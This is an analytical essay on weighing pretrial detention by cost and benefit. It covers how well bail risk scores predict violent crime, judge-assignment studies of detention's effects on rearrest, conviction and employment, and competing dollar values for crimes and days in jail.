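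Their models also show how a calibration error can arise. Only 3.8% of the people in the data failed to appear, but Steging and Zbiegień trained on sets with equal numbers of failures and appearances, a common way to handle a rare outcome. A model trained this way on the recorded outcomes assigns a risk of about 50% to someone whose real risk is about 4%. A court would have to convert the output before using it as p.

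Better data on what judges knew can narrow the range. In the Utah trial, judges made the first decision from a paper file, without a hearing, so Imai, Shin and colleagues could obtain nearly everything the judge saw, including the officer's sworn account of the arrest. They could then compare people with similar files who received different decisions. The raw rates alone would be misleading. Among people for whom the PSA recommended release and whose judges did not see the score, 9.8% of those released without cash bail had a new arrest within two years, against 14.0% of those given cash bail. The cash bail group may have been riskier to begin with, or bail may have made new arrests more likely. Any time they spent in jail would also lower their recorded arrest rate, because the trial could not record new crime during that time.

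### Why violent crime is hard to predict

Moore and colleagues used their New Mexico data to test proposals to jail more people. Under state law, a prosecutor who wants to detain someone must prove that the person is dangerous. Legislators had proposed presuming danger for whole classes of defendants, who would then have to prove otherwise. All 15,134 people in the data had been free for at least part of the time before trial, so the researchers could identify those each proposal would have covered and count their new charges. They assumed that no one would overcome the presumption.

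| Who would stay in jail | People | No new charge | New violent felony charge | People jailed per person with such a charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone now released | 15,134 | 82% | 3% | 33 |
| Anyone charged with a violent felony | 5,986 | 86% | 4% | 26 |
| Anyone with three or more violent convictions | 970 | 77% | 5% | 21 |
| House Bill 27: a serious violent or gun charge, or a past missed court date or broken release condition | 9,501 | 80% | 4% | 27 |
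| Top PSA score for new crime plus the violence flag | 453 | 71% | 7% | 15 |

The PSA group did best, but 93% of its members had no new violent felony charge. House Bill 27 would have jailed nearly two thirds of the people now released and done little better than picking them at random. Even the seriousness of the charge was a poor guide. Of 136 people charged with a first-degree felony, four had a new violent felony charge.

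These figures apply only to people whom judges released. Judges had been granting about half of prosecutors' requests for detention, so some of the most dangerous defendants were probably missing from the data. Moore and colleagues accept that the PSA may separate high-risk from low-risk people better among everyone arrested. Some violent felonies also go unreported. If only half led to a charge, the court would jail seven or eight people per violent felony in the top PSA group, not 15. Some crimes may also be easier to predict. In an earlier study of domestic abuse that they cite, 21% of the people an algorithm picked out were arrested again.

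Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, argues that low hit rates are unavoidable when the outcome is rare. The likelihood ratio compares how often a tool flags people who would commit a violent crime with how often it flags people who would not. Take 1,000 defendants, of whom 30, or 3%, would commit one. A tool that flags 40% of those 30 and 10% of the other 970 has a likelihood ratio of 4. It flags 12 people correctly and 97 wrongly, so the flag is right 11% of the time. In general,

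**odds that a flag is right = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio.**

The odds before the flag are 30 to 970, so a flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Pollanen puts the ratio for current tools at 2 to 6, including 4.3 for COMPAS in Broward County. The New Mexico counts give a ratio of about 2.3 for the top PSA group, at the low end of that range.

The arithmetic is sound, but the limit on how high a tool's likelihood ratio can be comes from past results, and the ratio can change with the population, the outcome and the cutoff. A stricter cutoff may raise it, though Pollanen expects that reaching a 50% probability with the PSA would mean flagging very few people and missing most of the violence. The 3% figure applies only to violent felonies before trial. If 20% of defendants would have any new arrest, a likelihood ratio of 4 is enough for a flag to be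 right half the time.

Selective labels are also a point in the tools' favour, since the true rate of violence may be higher among everyone arrested than among those released. Pollanen answers that doubling the rate to 6% would still require a ratio of about 16. That answer holds up, because even with a 6% rate and a ratio of 6, the best in Pollanen's range, a flag would be right only 28% of the time.

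The 50% benchmark is the weaker part of the argument. Pollanen offers it as an analogy with the legal standard of "more likely than not", not as a rule of detention law, but 50% has no special role in a cost-benefit rule. Pollanen proves that recalibrating a score cannot make it better at separating people who will offend from people who won't. This is a serious problem for a judge who wants to be confident about the person in court, but the cost-benefit rule needs only an accurate probability, and 11% can be accurate. If a violent felony is 20 times as bad as the detention, the break-even probability is 5%, so a flag that is right 11% of the time is enough to justify detention.

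Moore and colleagues calculate that a narrower version of House Bill 27 would be justified if failing to prevent a violent crime were about 12 times as bad as jailing someone who would have had no new charge. At a ratio of about 16, jailing every felony defendant would be justified. These ratios leave out the harm of jailing people who would have had a new charge. Including that harm, as the rule does, raises them to about 16 and 20. To justify detaining people in the top PSA group by violent felony charges alone, a court would have to consider each violent felony at least 15 times as bad as one detention.

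## How much crime detention prevents and causes

To act on a risk score, a court also has to know how jailing the person would affect their offending. Many detained people get out before their case ends, and some offend then. Others may offend more after the case than they would have if the judge had released them. The rule therefore needs the number of crimes a person would commit over the next few years if released, minus the number they would commit if detained.

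Part of that difference is incapacitation, the crime that jail prevents in the community while the person is inside. Jail also prevents missed court dates. Both effects end when the case ends, which is when the effect on later crime (d in the rule) starts, and that effect may last for years.

Comparing the rearrest rates of detained and released people can't measure how much crime detention prevents or causes, because the two groups differ from the start. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) covers about 421,000 cases from Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County between 2006 and 2014, and counts people as detained if they were still in jail three days after the bail hearing. Within two years, 46% of the detained group had a new arrest, against 40% of the released group. Detention may have caused this gap, but 63% of the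 detained group faced a felony charge, against 33% of the released group, and the detained group was also much more likely to have had another offence in the past year.

Comparing people by how many days they spent in jail has the same weakness. Someone released on the first day may have a less serious charge, more savings, or a relative who can post bail, and any of these could explain why that person doesn't commit crimes later.

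### Strict and lenient judges

Dobbie and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing people who happened to see different judges, some of whom release many more people than others. Philadelphia has six bail judges at any one time, who rotate through morning, afternoon and night shifts on every day of the week. In Miami-Dade, where the study used only weekend cases, about 60 judges a year take turns working weekends. The judge on duty makes the bail decision, usually within a day of the arrest, so the accused has little chance to choose a judge.

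Suppose that a strict judge and a lenient judge each hear 1,000 similar cases. The strict judge releases 500 people and the lenient judge releases 600. Before their cases end, 150 of the strict judge's defendants have a new arrest, and 170 of the lenient judge's do. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the 20 extra arrests must come from the 100 extra releases, so release raised the chance of a new arrest by 20 percentage points for those 100 people. In general,

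**effect of release = difference in outcome rates / difference in release rates.**

Here that is 2% divided by 10%, or 20%. The real calculation uses many judges and compares only cases from the same court and similar times. It measures each judge's leniency from their other defendants, so that a person's own case can't influence the measure. A person was 6.4 percentage points more likely to be released if their judge released 10 percentage points more people in other cases.

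The 100 people in the example are marginal defendants, whom a strict judge would detain and a lenient judge would release. To read the result as the effect of detention on them, a researcher has to assume several things:

- **Strict and lenient judges see similar people.** Dobbie and colleagues checked this against age, race, charge, criminal record, earnings and other facts, and together these did not predict which kind of judge a person got.
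- **The bail judge affects later outcomes only through release.** Other judges handle the trial and sentence, which helps. But a lenient judge might also attach conditions, such as drug treatment, that change behaviour. Dobbie and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among release with no conditions, with non-financial conditions and with money bail, though no test can fully settle the point.
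- **Anyone whom a strict judge would release, a lenient judge would release too.** This fails if, for example, a generally lenient judge is unusually hard on people accused of assault. Stevenson, who studied the same Philadelphia courts, argued that such cases were common enough to matter. When Dobbie and colleagues measured leniency separately for each type of crime, their results were very similar.

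The larger limitation is that marginal defendants made up only about 13% of the people in the study. Every judge would have released another 51% and detained the remaining 36%. The design gives no estimate for either group, and the people who most worry judges are mostly in the group every judge would detain. Marginal defendants were 14 percentage points more likely than the average defendant to face only a misdemeanour charge and 16 points more likely to face a non-violent one. *The US Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021), a review of this research, warns that its estimates could be too high or too low for a larger change, such as ending cash bail and releasing nearly everyone.

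A court that wants to detain fewer of the defendants who are borderline cases under current practice can therefore rely on these estimates. For a man with four robbery convictions, the court would have to guess how closely his response to jail would resemble that of borderline defendants, so it can't rely on the estimates in his case.

### Philadelphia and Miami

The table shows Dobbie and colleagues' estimates of the effect of detention on marginal defendants, in percentage points. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

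| Outcome | Effect of detention | Range |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest before the case ends | −19 | −27 to −11 |
| New arrest after the case ends | +12 | +1 to +23 |
| Any new arrest within two years | −1.5 | −14 to +11 |
| Missed court date (Philadelphia only) | −16 | −25 to −7 |
| Flight from the area (Philadelphia only) | −0.5 | −1.3 to +0.3 |
| Conviction | +14 | +6 to +22 |
| Formal job three to four years later | −9 | −21 to +2 |

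Measured by new criminal counts, detention prevented 1.09 counts per person before the case ended and caused 0.73 afterwards. The later crime therefore offset about two thirds of the crime prevented, though the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. Dobbie and colleagues conclude that the two effects almost cancelled out, which is true of the third row, where the measure is whether a person had any new arrest in two years. The figure in that row is 1.5 rather than 7 (19 minus 12), at least partly because someone arrested both before and after the end of the case counts only once. A cost-benefit rule should count every crime, so the number of new criminal counts is a better guide.

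The range in the third row is also wide. It is consistent with detention preventing a new arrest for one marginal defendant in seven, but also with detention causing a new arrest for one in nine. "No detectable effect" here means that the estimate is too imprecise to show whether detention prevents or causes more new arrests. The later-crime estimate was also more sensitive than the others to changes in method.

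The pretrial effect is surprisingly large, given that detention kept marginal defendants in jail for only about 14 extra days before their cases ended. To prevent 19 arrests per hundred people in that time, jail would have to prevent more than one per hundred people each day. The California figure of 14.6% within 30 days is about half an arrest per hundred people each day. Released people's cases lasted about 41 days longer, which could explain part of the effect because they had more time to be arrested pretrial. But Dobbie and colleagues got similar results when they split the period at the median case length for everyone, which should remove that problem. Chance may have raised the estimate, and the low end of the range, 11, fits the jail time better.

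A court can't always assume that detention prevents all of the predicted risk, because many detained people are released before their case ends. Of the people still in jail after three days, 41% got out before their case ended, and 15.5% of the detained group had a new arrest in that period. If a judge detains someone by setting bail that a relative pays two weeks later, the person is incapacitated for only two weeks of a six-month case.

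Detention also prevented missed court dates, but only 0.2% of the detained group left the area to escape the case, and the estimated effect of release on flight was half a percentage point. Babii and colleagues valued avoiding a missed court date at $518, so preventing 16 missed dates per hundred people is worth about $80 for each person detained. Courts can also prevent some missed dates without jail. Dobbie and Yang cite research in which cheap text-message reminders sharply reduced them.

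The rise in convictions came mainly from guilty pleas. A person jailed on a minor charge can often go home by pleading guilty and accepting time served as the sentence, while someone already at home can wait for a better offer. Such pleas would also explain why detention had no clear effect on whether people went to jail after their case. The extra convictions are a harm if the people pleading guilty are innocent, because detention has then produced wrongful convictions. If they are guilty, their pleas may save the court some trials.

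The effect on work seems to follow from those convictions. By the third and fourth years, everyone whom release had helped into work had no conviction in the original case. Job loss during the jail stay was apparently not the main cause, because only 16% of those with a job before arrest stayed with the same employer in the following year, and release did not change that. The estimate for work is less certain than the one for convictions, and its range just includes zero. If it is right, it may also help explain the later crime, since Dobbie and colleagues found some signs that the people who found work after release were the ones who stayed out of trouble.

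The effects of detention may also depend on a person's record, though the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. For people with no offence in the past year, detention prevented 18 new arrests per hundred before the case ended and caused 16 afterwards. For people with a recent offence, it prevented 23 and caused 5. A first conviction might do more damage than a fifth, which would explain the pattern. If the pattern is real, it favours a rule that detains by risk.

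### New York and Houston

Leslie and Pope (2017), in *The Unintended Impact of Pretrial Detention on Case Outcomes*, applied the judge-assignment design to nearly a million criminal cases in New York City. Detention raised felony defendants' chance of conviction by 13 percentage points, close to the 14-point increase in Philadelphia and Miami. It also reduced new arrests while the case was open, but an increase in the two years after the case offset most of that reduction. This partial offset is more consistent with the results for the number of charges in Philadelphia and Miami than with the claim that the two effects cancel.

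Detention may cause more crime than it prevents when the charge is minor. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2016) examined 380,689 misdemeanour cases from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. More than half of the defendants stayed in jail until their case ended. The median case lasted at most three days for these defendants and 125 days for those who were released.

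The study compared detained and released people with the same bail amount, the same type of charge out of 121 types, similar criminal records and the same postcode area, among other things, rather than using differences between judges. Detained people were 24 percentage points more likely to be convicted before these adjustments and 14 points more likely after them. As in Philadelphia and Miami, the effect was larger for people without a record. It was 20 points for those with no earlier charges in the county and 9 points for the rest.

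Heaton and colleagues checked the conviction result with a natural experiment. People with a Thursday bail hearing got out more often than people with a Tuesday hearing (44% against 41%), although judges set the same average bail for both groups. This is probably because friends and relatives can more easily bring the money at the weekend, soon after payday. Based on this comparison, detention raised the chance of conviction by an estimated 20 percentage points. It is much less precise than the main estimate of 14 points, but it suggests that the main result is not just due to detained people having worse cases.

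For new crime, they followed people for 18 months after the bail hearing:

| New charges per 100 people | Released | Detained, after adjustment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanours | 28 | 34 | +6 |
| Felonies | 13 | 17 | +4 |

Jail prevented crime at first. For about 19 days, detained people had fewer new misdemeanour charges than comparable released people, but by day 30 they had more. For felonies, this reversal took a few months. Because the follow-up started at the bail hearing, these totals already include the crime that jail prevented. A court can't use them as d in the rule, because that would subtract the prevented crime twice.

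The crime result is weaker than the conviction result, because the Thursday comparison was too imprecise to check it. Its estimate of the effect on felonies ranged from a 59% reduction to a 219% increase. The figures therefore depend on whether people who can pay bail are otherwise like people with the same charge, record and bail who can't. Those who can pay may have a job or a steadier family, and may have been less likely to reoffend anyway. Prosecutors may also be more willing to bring a doubtful new charge against someone who already has a conviction, so detention could increase charges without increasing crime. Still, a net increase in crime is plausible for these cases, because three days in jail can't prevent much crime and a conviction lasts far longer.

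### Evidence from releasing more people

Changes in bail policy provide another test of detention's effects. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences without bail. The programme cut their total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests before trial rose by 0.7 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

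These are averages over everyone in the programme, including people who would have been released anyway, so they will be smaller than the effects on marginal defendants. The ratio between the two effects is more informative. In Philadelphia and Miami, release increased new pretrial arrests slightly more than it increased missed court dates. If the same had been true in Kentucky, the 3.3-point rise in missed court dates would have come with a rise of about 4 points in new arrests. The actual rise in arrests was much smaller, which suggests that jailing low-level arrestees there had prevented missed hearings but little crime.

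In 2017, a Maryland rule told courts to set bail only to secure a defendant's return to court, and to set an amount the defendant could pay. Jelveh and Becker, in *What Is Bail For?*, compared about 179,000 bail decisions from before and after the change, using neighbouring Virginia to account for trends common to both states. Before the rule, 86% of pretrial detention came from unpaid bail. When the rule took effect, the share of people released rose by about 10 percentage points, and that increase later roughly doubled. They found no detectable increase in missed court dates or in new arrests within a year.

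That is reassuring about the policy, but it is weak evidence about how detention affects each person. Suppose that release raised each additional released person's chance of a new arrest within a year by 15 percentage points. If an extra 10% of defendants were released, the statewide rearrest rate would rise by only 1.5 points, which a study could easily miss. Jelveh and Becker also conclude that the rule changed the form of detention more than its length, because judges began to order some people held without bail instead. If total time in jail changed little, we would expect little change in crime.

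When Philadelphia prosecutors stopped asking for money bail in lower-level cases, neither missed court dates nor new crime detectably rose. Dobbie and Yang note that the overall release rate hadn't changed, so the result is evidence that having money at stake does little to make released people return to court or avoid new crime. It doesn't show that detention fails to prevent crime.

New York's reform, which limited the charges for which courts could set money bail, is more relevant to a rule that uses risk scores. According to Jelveh and Becker, evaluators found less reoffending among the people it covered, especially in the low-risk group, but more in a high-risk subgroup. In a 2025 follow-up, Ropac found that the reductions in New York City lasted for more than fifty months, while the reform had no effect elsewhere in the state.

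In all the recent studies, courts released more people facing lesser charges without a detectable overall rise in new arrests. The studies don't support the same conclusion for high-risk people, and New York's results are evidence against it.

### When later crime cancels the crime prevented

Suppose that detention leads ten more people in every hundred to be arrested again after their case, slightly below the estimate of 12 for Philadelphia and Miami. Whether that cancels the benefit depends on how many arrests jail prevents while people are detained. The table uses the rates of new arrests or charges that Severson and colleagues found for three PSA scores in two New Mexico districts. The rates are converted to 30-day and 90-day figures, assuming that the daily risk is constant and that people stay in jail for the whole period.

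| PSA score for new criminal activity | Prevented by 30 days in jail, per 100 people | Net of ten later arrests | Prevented by 90 days in jail, per 100 people | Net of ten later arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −8 | 6 | −4 |
| 4 | 8 | −2 | 23 | +13 |
| 6 | 13 | +3 | 33 | +23 |

A month in jail for people with a score of 4 prevents eight arrests and causes ten. If the crimes it prevents are as serious as the ones it later causes, detention fails the rule whatever value the court places on crime or jail time, because it causes more crime than it prevents. Even for people with the top score, a month in jail prevents only three arrests per hundred people on net, less than a quarter of what the score alone would suggest.

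The comparison between crimes prevented and later crimes can also depend on how serious they are. If jail prevents robberies and the later arrests are for shoplifting, ten later arrests offset only a small part of the benefit. The estimates for Philadelphia and Miami don't separate crimes by seriousness. In Harris County, felonies made up four of the ten extra charges per hundred people, so a court shouldn't assume that the later crimes are minor.

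The table also uses the same effect of detention on later crime for every score and both lengths of stay, although the effect may be smaller for people with long records and larger after a longer time in jail. The size of the effect is uncertain, with estimates for Philadelphia and Miami ranging from 1 to 23 points. On balance, jailing a hundred people with a score of 4 for 90 days prevents 22 arrests if the effect is 1 point and none if it is 23 points.

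## Money values for crimes and for days in jail

A court that knows how many crimes a detention would prevent still needs a common unit to weigh them against the time in jail. Most researchers use money, which lets them add together a broken jaw, a stolen car and a lost job. But the dollar values differ enormously between studies, and some depend on how much money the people involved have.

The values for crimes and jail days also have to be in the same year's dollars. If a court compared the cost of a robbery in 2014 dollars with the cost of jail in this year's dollars, detention would look too expensive.

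### How researchers price a crime

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed experts and found no commonly used method for estimating the cost of crime. GAO's *Costs of Crime* (2017) describes four methods, all with limitations. One is to infer the cost from markets, such as from lower house prices where crime is high. The other three are adding up losses, using jury awards, and asking people what they would pay for less crime.

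Adding up losses means counting the victim's medical bills, missed work and stolen property, then the cost of police, courts and prison. Some analysts also include the lawful work that the offender gave up. Analysts can at least partly check these tangible costs against records, but the total leaves out pain and fear.

Some researchers estimate the money value of pain from what juries award to injured people who sue. If a jury awards $80,000 to someone with $20,000 in medical bills and lost wages, researchers can use the other $60,000 as the value of pain and suffering for crime victims with similar injuries. But few victims sue the person who robbed them, who rarely has the money to pay, so the cases that reach a jury may be unusual.

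Researchers use surveys of willingness to pay to try to capture the full cost of crime, including the fear of people who never become victims. Wheeler (2026) explains the arithmetic in *Notes on Valuing the Cost of Crime*. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 in extra tax for safer pavements that cut the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death.

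*Valuing the benefits of reducing firearm violence in the United States* (Cook and Ludwig, 2025) used this method and found that households would pay an average of $744 a year for 20% less gun violence. That comes to $97.6 billion across the country, twice a recent estimate that added up the costs of injuries. Dividing the total by the number of shootings prevented gives a price per shooting. If a 20% cut meant 20,000 fewer shootings, preventing each one would be worth about $4.9 million.

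Wheeler thinks such survey figures are "junk", because people will agree to almost any small payment they don't have to make. In one survey, participants who received $1 for taking part said they would pay an average of $200 for better street lighting. Wheeler would count only verifiable costs, which lowers the cost of an aggravated assault from about $100,000 in surveys to about $10,000 in police labour.

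The criticism of surveys is fair, and a police chief preparing a budget has good reason to prefer the lower police figure. For the detention rule, that figure is better read as a minimum, because a court also needs to count the harm to the victim. Relying only on verifiable costs can also be misleading. Wheeler notes that medical bills are higher when a shooting victim is saved than when the victim dies, so counting only bills would make saving the victim look like a loss. If a court ignored victims' pain because there is no bill for it, it would also have to ignore the accused person's loss of liberty.

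### Prices for particular crimes

In *Costs of Pretrial Detention*, Baughman collected cost estimates from several studies and converted them to 2014 dollars. The tangible, intangible and total costs in the table come from a single study, and the low and high estimates come mostly from two others. Intangible costs are the victim's pain, stress and lower quality of life.

| Offence | Tangible | Intangible | Total | Low estimate | High estimate |
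|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | $1,420,857 | $9,333,475 | $10,754,332 | $4,602,326 | $18,780,120 |
| Rape or sexual assault | $45,608 | $220,724 | $266,332 | $136,191 | $488,243 |
| Aggravated assault | $21,528 | $105,057 | $126,585 | $14,715 | $158,250 |
| Robbery | $23,630 | $24,959 | $48,589 | $12,523 | $364,898 |
| Burglary | $6,820 | $355 | $7,175 | $2,192 | $44,875 |
| Larceny (theft) | $3,895 | $11 | $3,906 | $580 | $3,839 |

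Intangible costs, such as pain, are 83% of the total cost of an aggravated assault and 5% of the total for a burglary. A court can therefore estimate the cost of a burglary without deciding how to value pain, but most of the estimate for an assault depends on that decision.

The high estimate for robbery is 29 times the low one, which covers only what victims lose. The high estimate comes from research at Iowa State University, and Security Magazine's *The True Cost of Crime* gives the original figure, $335,733, as the cost of an armed robbery. A court that used the high estimate for someone who might snatch a handbag would greatly overstate the harm. Babii and colleagues averaged Baughman's low and high estimates in their pretrial application, but this doesn't solve the problem. The average for robbery is about $189,000, nearly four times the total in the table.

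Other American estimates differ even on which crimes are worse. RAND's *In Broad Daylight* put money values on the serious crimes of 2010, and NORC's *Personal Costs of Crime Are Lasting and Unequal* gives newer figures for the average harm per victim of violent crime.

| Offence | Baughman (2014 dollars) | RAND (crimes in 2010) | NORC (harm per victim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | $10,754,332 | $9,081,677 | – |
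| Rape or sexual assault | $266,332 | $228,572 | $13,892 |
| Aggravated assault | $126,585 | $91,694 | $49,491 |
| Robbery | $48,589 | $70,641 | $58,606 |
| Simple assault | – | – | $10,114 |
| Burglary | $7,175 | $13,751 | – |
| Larceny | $3,906 | $2,246 | – |

The three figures for robbery are fairly close. For aggravated assault, Baughman's is more than twice NORC's, and for sexual assault it is 19 times as high. Inflation can't explain these gaps. NORC mainly counts medical and mental health care, lost productivity and property, and the risk of death. This probably leaves out much of the harm of rape, so a court should be cautious about treating NORC's $13,892 as the full cost just because the estimate is newer.

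NORC also found that about one victim in ten suffers catastrophic costs, and that long-term care, disability and trauma cost much more than the emergency itself. The average for robbery therefore overstates the harm of most robberies and greatly understates the harm of a few.

*Incidence and Costs of Personal and Property Crimes in the USA, 2017* (Miller, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) gives the newest national total. It puts the cost of crime in 2017 at $2.6 trillion, with a range of $2.2 to $3.0 trillion. Of that, $620 billion was monetary. The other $1.95 trillion was the value of 10.9 million lost years of healthy life, or about $179,000 for each year. Miller said in a press release, PR Newswire's *Yearly Cost of Crime in US $2.6 Trillion*, that valuing healthy life as federal regulators typically do would raise the total by nearly a third, to $3.4 trillion. That implies about $255,000 for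 each lost year.

### How rare murders dominate the average

The seven types of serious crime in RAND's estimates cost $301 billion in 2010, or about $29,000 per crime. Murders were 0.14% of those crimes but 44% of the cost, and without them the average falls to about $16,000. Larceny, the most common type, made up 60% of the crimes and cost $2,246 each. If a court multiplied a defendant's risk of "any new crime" by $29,000, it would overstate the expected cost of releasing someone likely to shoplift, because murders raise the average.

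Pricing each type of crime separately avoids that mistake, but murder can still make up most of the expected cost of release. At Baughman's price, a one in a thousand chance of murder adds about $10,750, which is more than a 20% chance of robbery adds. No court can estimate such a small chance well. In the New Mexico data, 15 of 15,134 released people had a new first-degree felony charge. Even if all 15 charges had been for murder, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.6 per thousand, which would put the expected cost of murder between about $6,000 and $17,600 per person.

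In Yang's cost-benefit calculation, including murder changes detention's effect on crime from a saving to a cost. Yang multiplied detention's estimated effect on eight types of crime by the price of each, counting both the crimes that jail prevents and those it later causes. At the higher prices, detaining a marginal defendant added $70,104 to the cost of crime. Murder alone added about $104,000, because the estimates implied nine extra murder counts for every thousand people detained, at $11.56 million each. The other seven types together reduced the cost by about $34,000. Nine extra murder counts per thousand would be a huge effect for a short stay in jail, and effects on such a rare crime are hard to estimate precisely. An analyst should at least report the total with and without murder.

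A court can also combine murder with other serious violence. Based on RAND's figures, the average is about $259,000 for murders and aggravated assaults together, against $91,694 for an aggravated assault alone. The court then needs only the chance of serious violence, which it can estimate much better than the chance of murder. The drawback is that this approach assumes the defendant's violence would be fatal as often as serious violence in general. NORC's price for an assault already includes the risk that the victim dies, so an analyst who uses it shouldn't add a separate price for the same deaths.

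Crimes that never lead to an arrest create a similar problem. Baughman puts the cost of a felony without an arrest at $40,338. Babii and colleagues add that sum and their $518 for a missed court date to the price of every new crime, before scaling the result down. This treats everyone with a new arrest as if they would also have committed an undetected felony and missed court. The value of preventing a theft rises from about $2,200 to $43,000, or from about 1% of the value of preventing a robbery to 19%. A court should multiply the cost of an undetected felony by the chance that one happens. If it has already raised its crime estimates to allow for unreported crime, it should leave this cost out.

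### What a day in jail costs

Baughman also estimated the harm of detention in dollars, and Babii and colleagues used those estimates to calculate their figure of $347 a day. The table shows the calculation, in 2014 dollars.

| Component | Calculation | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of freedom | $1,036 for 90 days | $12 |
| Lost income | $31,028 a year | $85 |
| Childcare | $1,938 a year | $5 |
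| Strain on relationships | 17% of people are married, and a marriage is worth $103,670 a year | $48 |
| Sexual assault in jail | 3.2% chance a year, at $136,191 | $12 |
| Running the jail | $31,406 a year | $86 |
| Lost federal tax | $5,142 a year | $14 |
| Lost state tax | $1,249 a year | $3 |
| Welfare for the family | $8,293 a year | $23 |
| **Sum of daily costs** | | **$288** |
| Lost housing | $1,565, spread over 30 days | $52 |
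| Stolen or lost property | $590, spread over 90 days | $7 |
| **Total** | | **$347** |

Baughman's printed daily figures don't all match these calculations. She lists $84 a day for relationships, but her formula gives $48. With her printed figures, the daily costs would total $331 instead of $288.

Several inputs are rough. The income figure is the average for US counties, but people in jail on bail they couldn't afford had a median income below $20,000. At $20,000 a year, lost income would be $55 a day, not $85. The relationship figure counts each day in jail as the loss of a full day's value of a marriage, and it leaves out time with an unmarried partner or a parent.

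The row for sexual assault in jail uses the low estimate from the crime table. If a court prices a rape outside jail at $266,332, it has to use the same price for a rape in jail, which raises the row from $12 to $23 a day. Otherwise it would be treating the same crime as less serious because the victim is a detainee.

Housing and property are one-time losses. Baughman counts them only for people detained for more than 60 days. Babii and colleagues turn them into daily costs, so a person jailed for 90 days appears to lose $4,700 in housing, three times the actual $1,565. For a five-day stay, they count about $260, while Baughman counts nothing.

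Both versions also count the full housing loss for everyone, though only 23% of the people in Baughman's source reported one, so the expected loss is about $360 per person. A 60-day threshold is doubtful too, since some people lose a place in a shelter after missing one curfew. The best approach would be to estimate the chance that a person has lost their home by each day of detention, and to count the loss once.

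### What bail payments reveal about freedom

The table's $12 value for a day of freedom comes from *Optimal Bail and the Value of Freedom* (Abrams and Rohlfs, 2011), which inferred it from whether people posted bail. If someone pays $800 to get out, freedom until trial must be worth at least $800 to them, while refusing to pay suggests it is worth less.

A defendant's decision whether to pay for release shows only a minimum or a maximum for how much they value freedom, so the method compares people who face different prices. If 60% of defendants pay when release costs $500 and 40% pay when it costs $1,500, then half would pay at around $1,000, and the typical defendant values freedom at about that much.

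The Philadelphia Bail Experiment randomly assigned defendants to groups with different recommended bail amounts. Without random assignment, comparing defendants with different bail amounts could be misleading, because judges might set higher bail for people with more serious charges, who may face longer waits or have different savings. Using the experiment, Abrams and Rohlfs found that the typical defendant would pay roughly $1,000 for 90 days of freedom, or less than 50 cents an hour.

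Poverty lowers this figure. The Bail Project (2025), a charity that pays bail for people who can't afford it, reports that roughly a third of people can't come up with even $400. Someone with $300 and nobody to borrow from can't buy a $1,000 bond, however badly they want to go home. The method would put the value of their freedom below $1,000 because it treats being unable to pay as being unwilling to pay.

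Baughman's other figures also suggest that $12 is too low. At $85 a day, 90 days in jail would cost a person about $7,650 in income. Anyone who stood to lose that much would gain by paying far more than $1,000 to get out, even if they didn't mind being in jail. Either the income figure is too high for these defendants or they couldn't raise the money, and probably both. Adding the two rows may also count some harm twice, since people who pay for release are partly paying to keep their wages.

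Surveys about crime also depend on ability to pay, but they cover households across the whole population. If a court uses surveys to value crime and bail to value freedom, it measures harm to victims by what the average household would pay and harm to defendants by what a much poorer group can raise from jail. The comparison then favours detention partly because defendants are poor.

Yang uses the bail figure only as a lower bound. The upper bound, $140 a day or about $51,000 a year, comes from laws that compensate people for wrongful convictions. This amount doesn't depend on the prisoner's savings, but a legislature may set it with its own budget in mind. It also compensates for prison after a wrongful conviction, which is a different harm from a few weeks in jail before trial. Detention adds an average of 14.4 days in jail for a marginal defendant, and Yang values that lost freedom at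 $158 to $2,015.

### Losses that last after release

Baughman's table covers only income that people lose while in jail. Yang adds losses that continue for years, using the estimates for marginal defendants in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade.

| Cost to a marginal defendant or the public | Yang's input |
|---|---|
| Loss of freedom | $158 to $2,015 |
| Lost lifetime earnings | $18,960 |
| Lost unemployment benefits and tax credits | $10,041 |
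| Running the jail, at $20 a day for 14.4 days | $288 |
| **Sum** | **$29,447 to $31,304** |

Yang's sum comes to more than $2,000 for each extra day in jail, about six times the $347 that Babii and colleagues use. Nearly all of it comes from earnings and benefits after release, so the two figures measure largely different things. Using $347 a day leaves out lasting damage. Yang's sum includes that damage, but analysts can't simply scale it by the number of days, because a person who loses a job and gets a conviction because of two weeks in jail doesn't suffer the same losses again in the next two weeks.

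The lifetime figure also depends on a long extrapolation. Detention reduced formal earnings by an estimated $948 a year. Yang assumes that the percentage loss stays the same for the rest of a person's working life, starting from an average age of 34, and discounts future losses by 3% a year. This makes the lifetime loss about 20 times the yearly loss. But the research followed people for only about four years. If the loss stopped after four years, it would be worth about $3,500, and if it stopped after ten, about $8,100. The yearly loss is also uncertain, as was the effect on employment behind it.

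Neither account puts a money value on every harm. Yang leaves out wrongful convictions and the effects on children and communities because good estimates don't exist, but these harms could be large. Baughman cites a cost of about $260,000 when a child drops out of school. If a parent's detention raised one child's chance of dropping out by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $2,600, as much as running a jail place for a month. But the studies that link jailed parents to trouble at school mostly compare families that already differed in other ways, so nobody knows whether detention has even that small an effect.

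Some benefits of detention are missing too. Yang found no study that measured whether the prospect of detention deters other people from crime, or how much money courts save when detained people plead guilty sooner.

### Which costs to count

Baughman counts $86 a day per prisoner for running the jail, while Yang counts $20 and reports estimates of $15 to $25. Baughman's figure is an average, the whole budget divided by the number of prisoners. Yang's is the marginal cost, the amount that spending changes when the jail holds one person more or less. It includes expenses such as food but leaves out the guards and the building, which cost the same whether the jail holds 400 people or 399.

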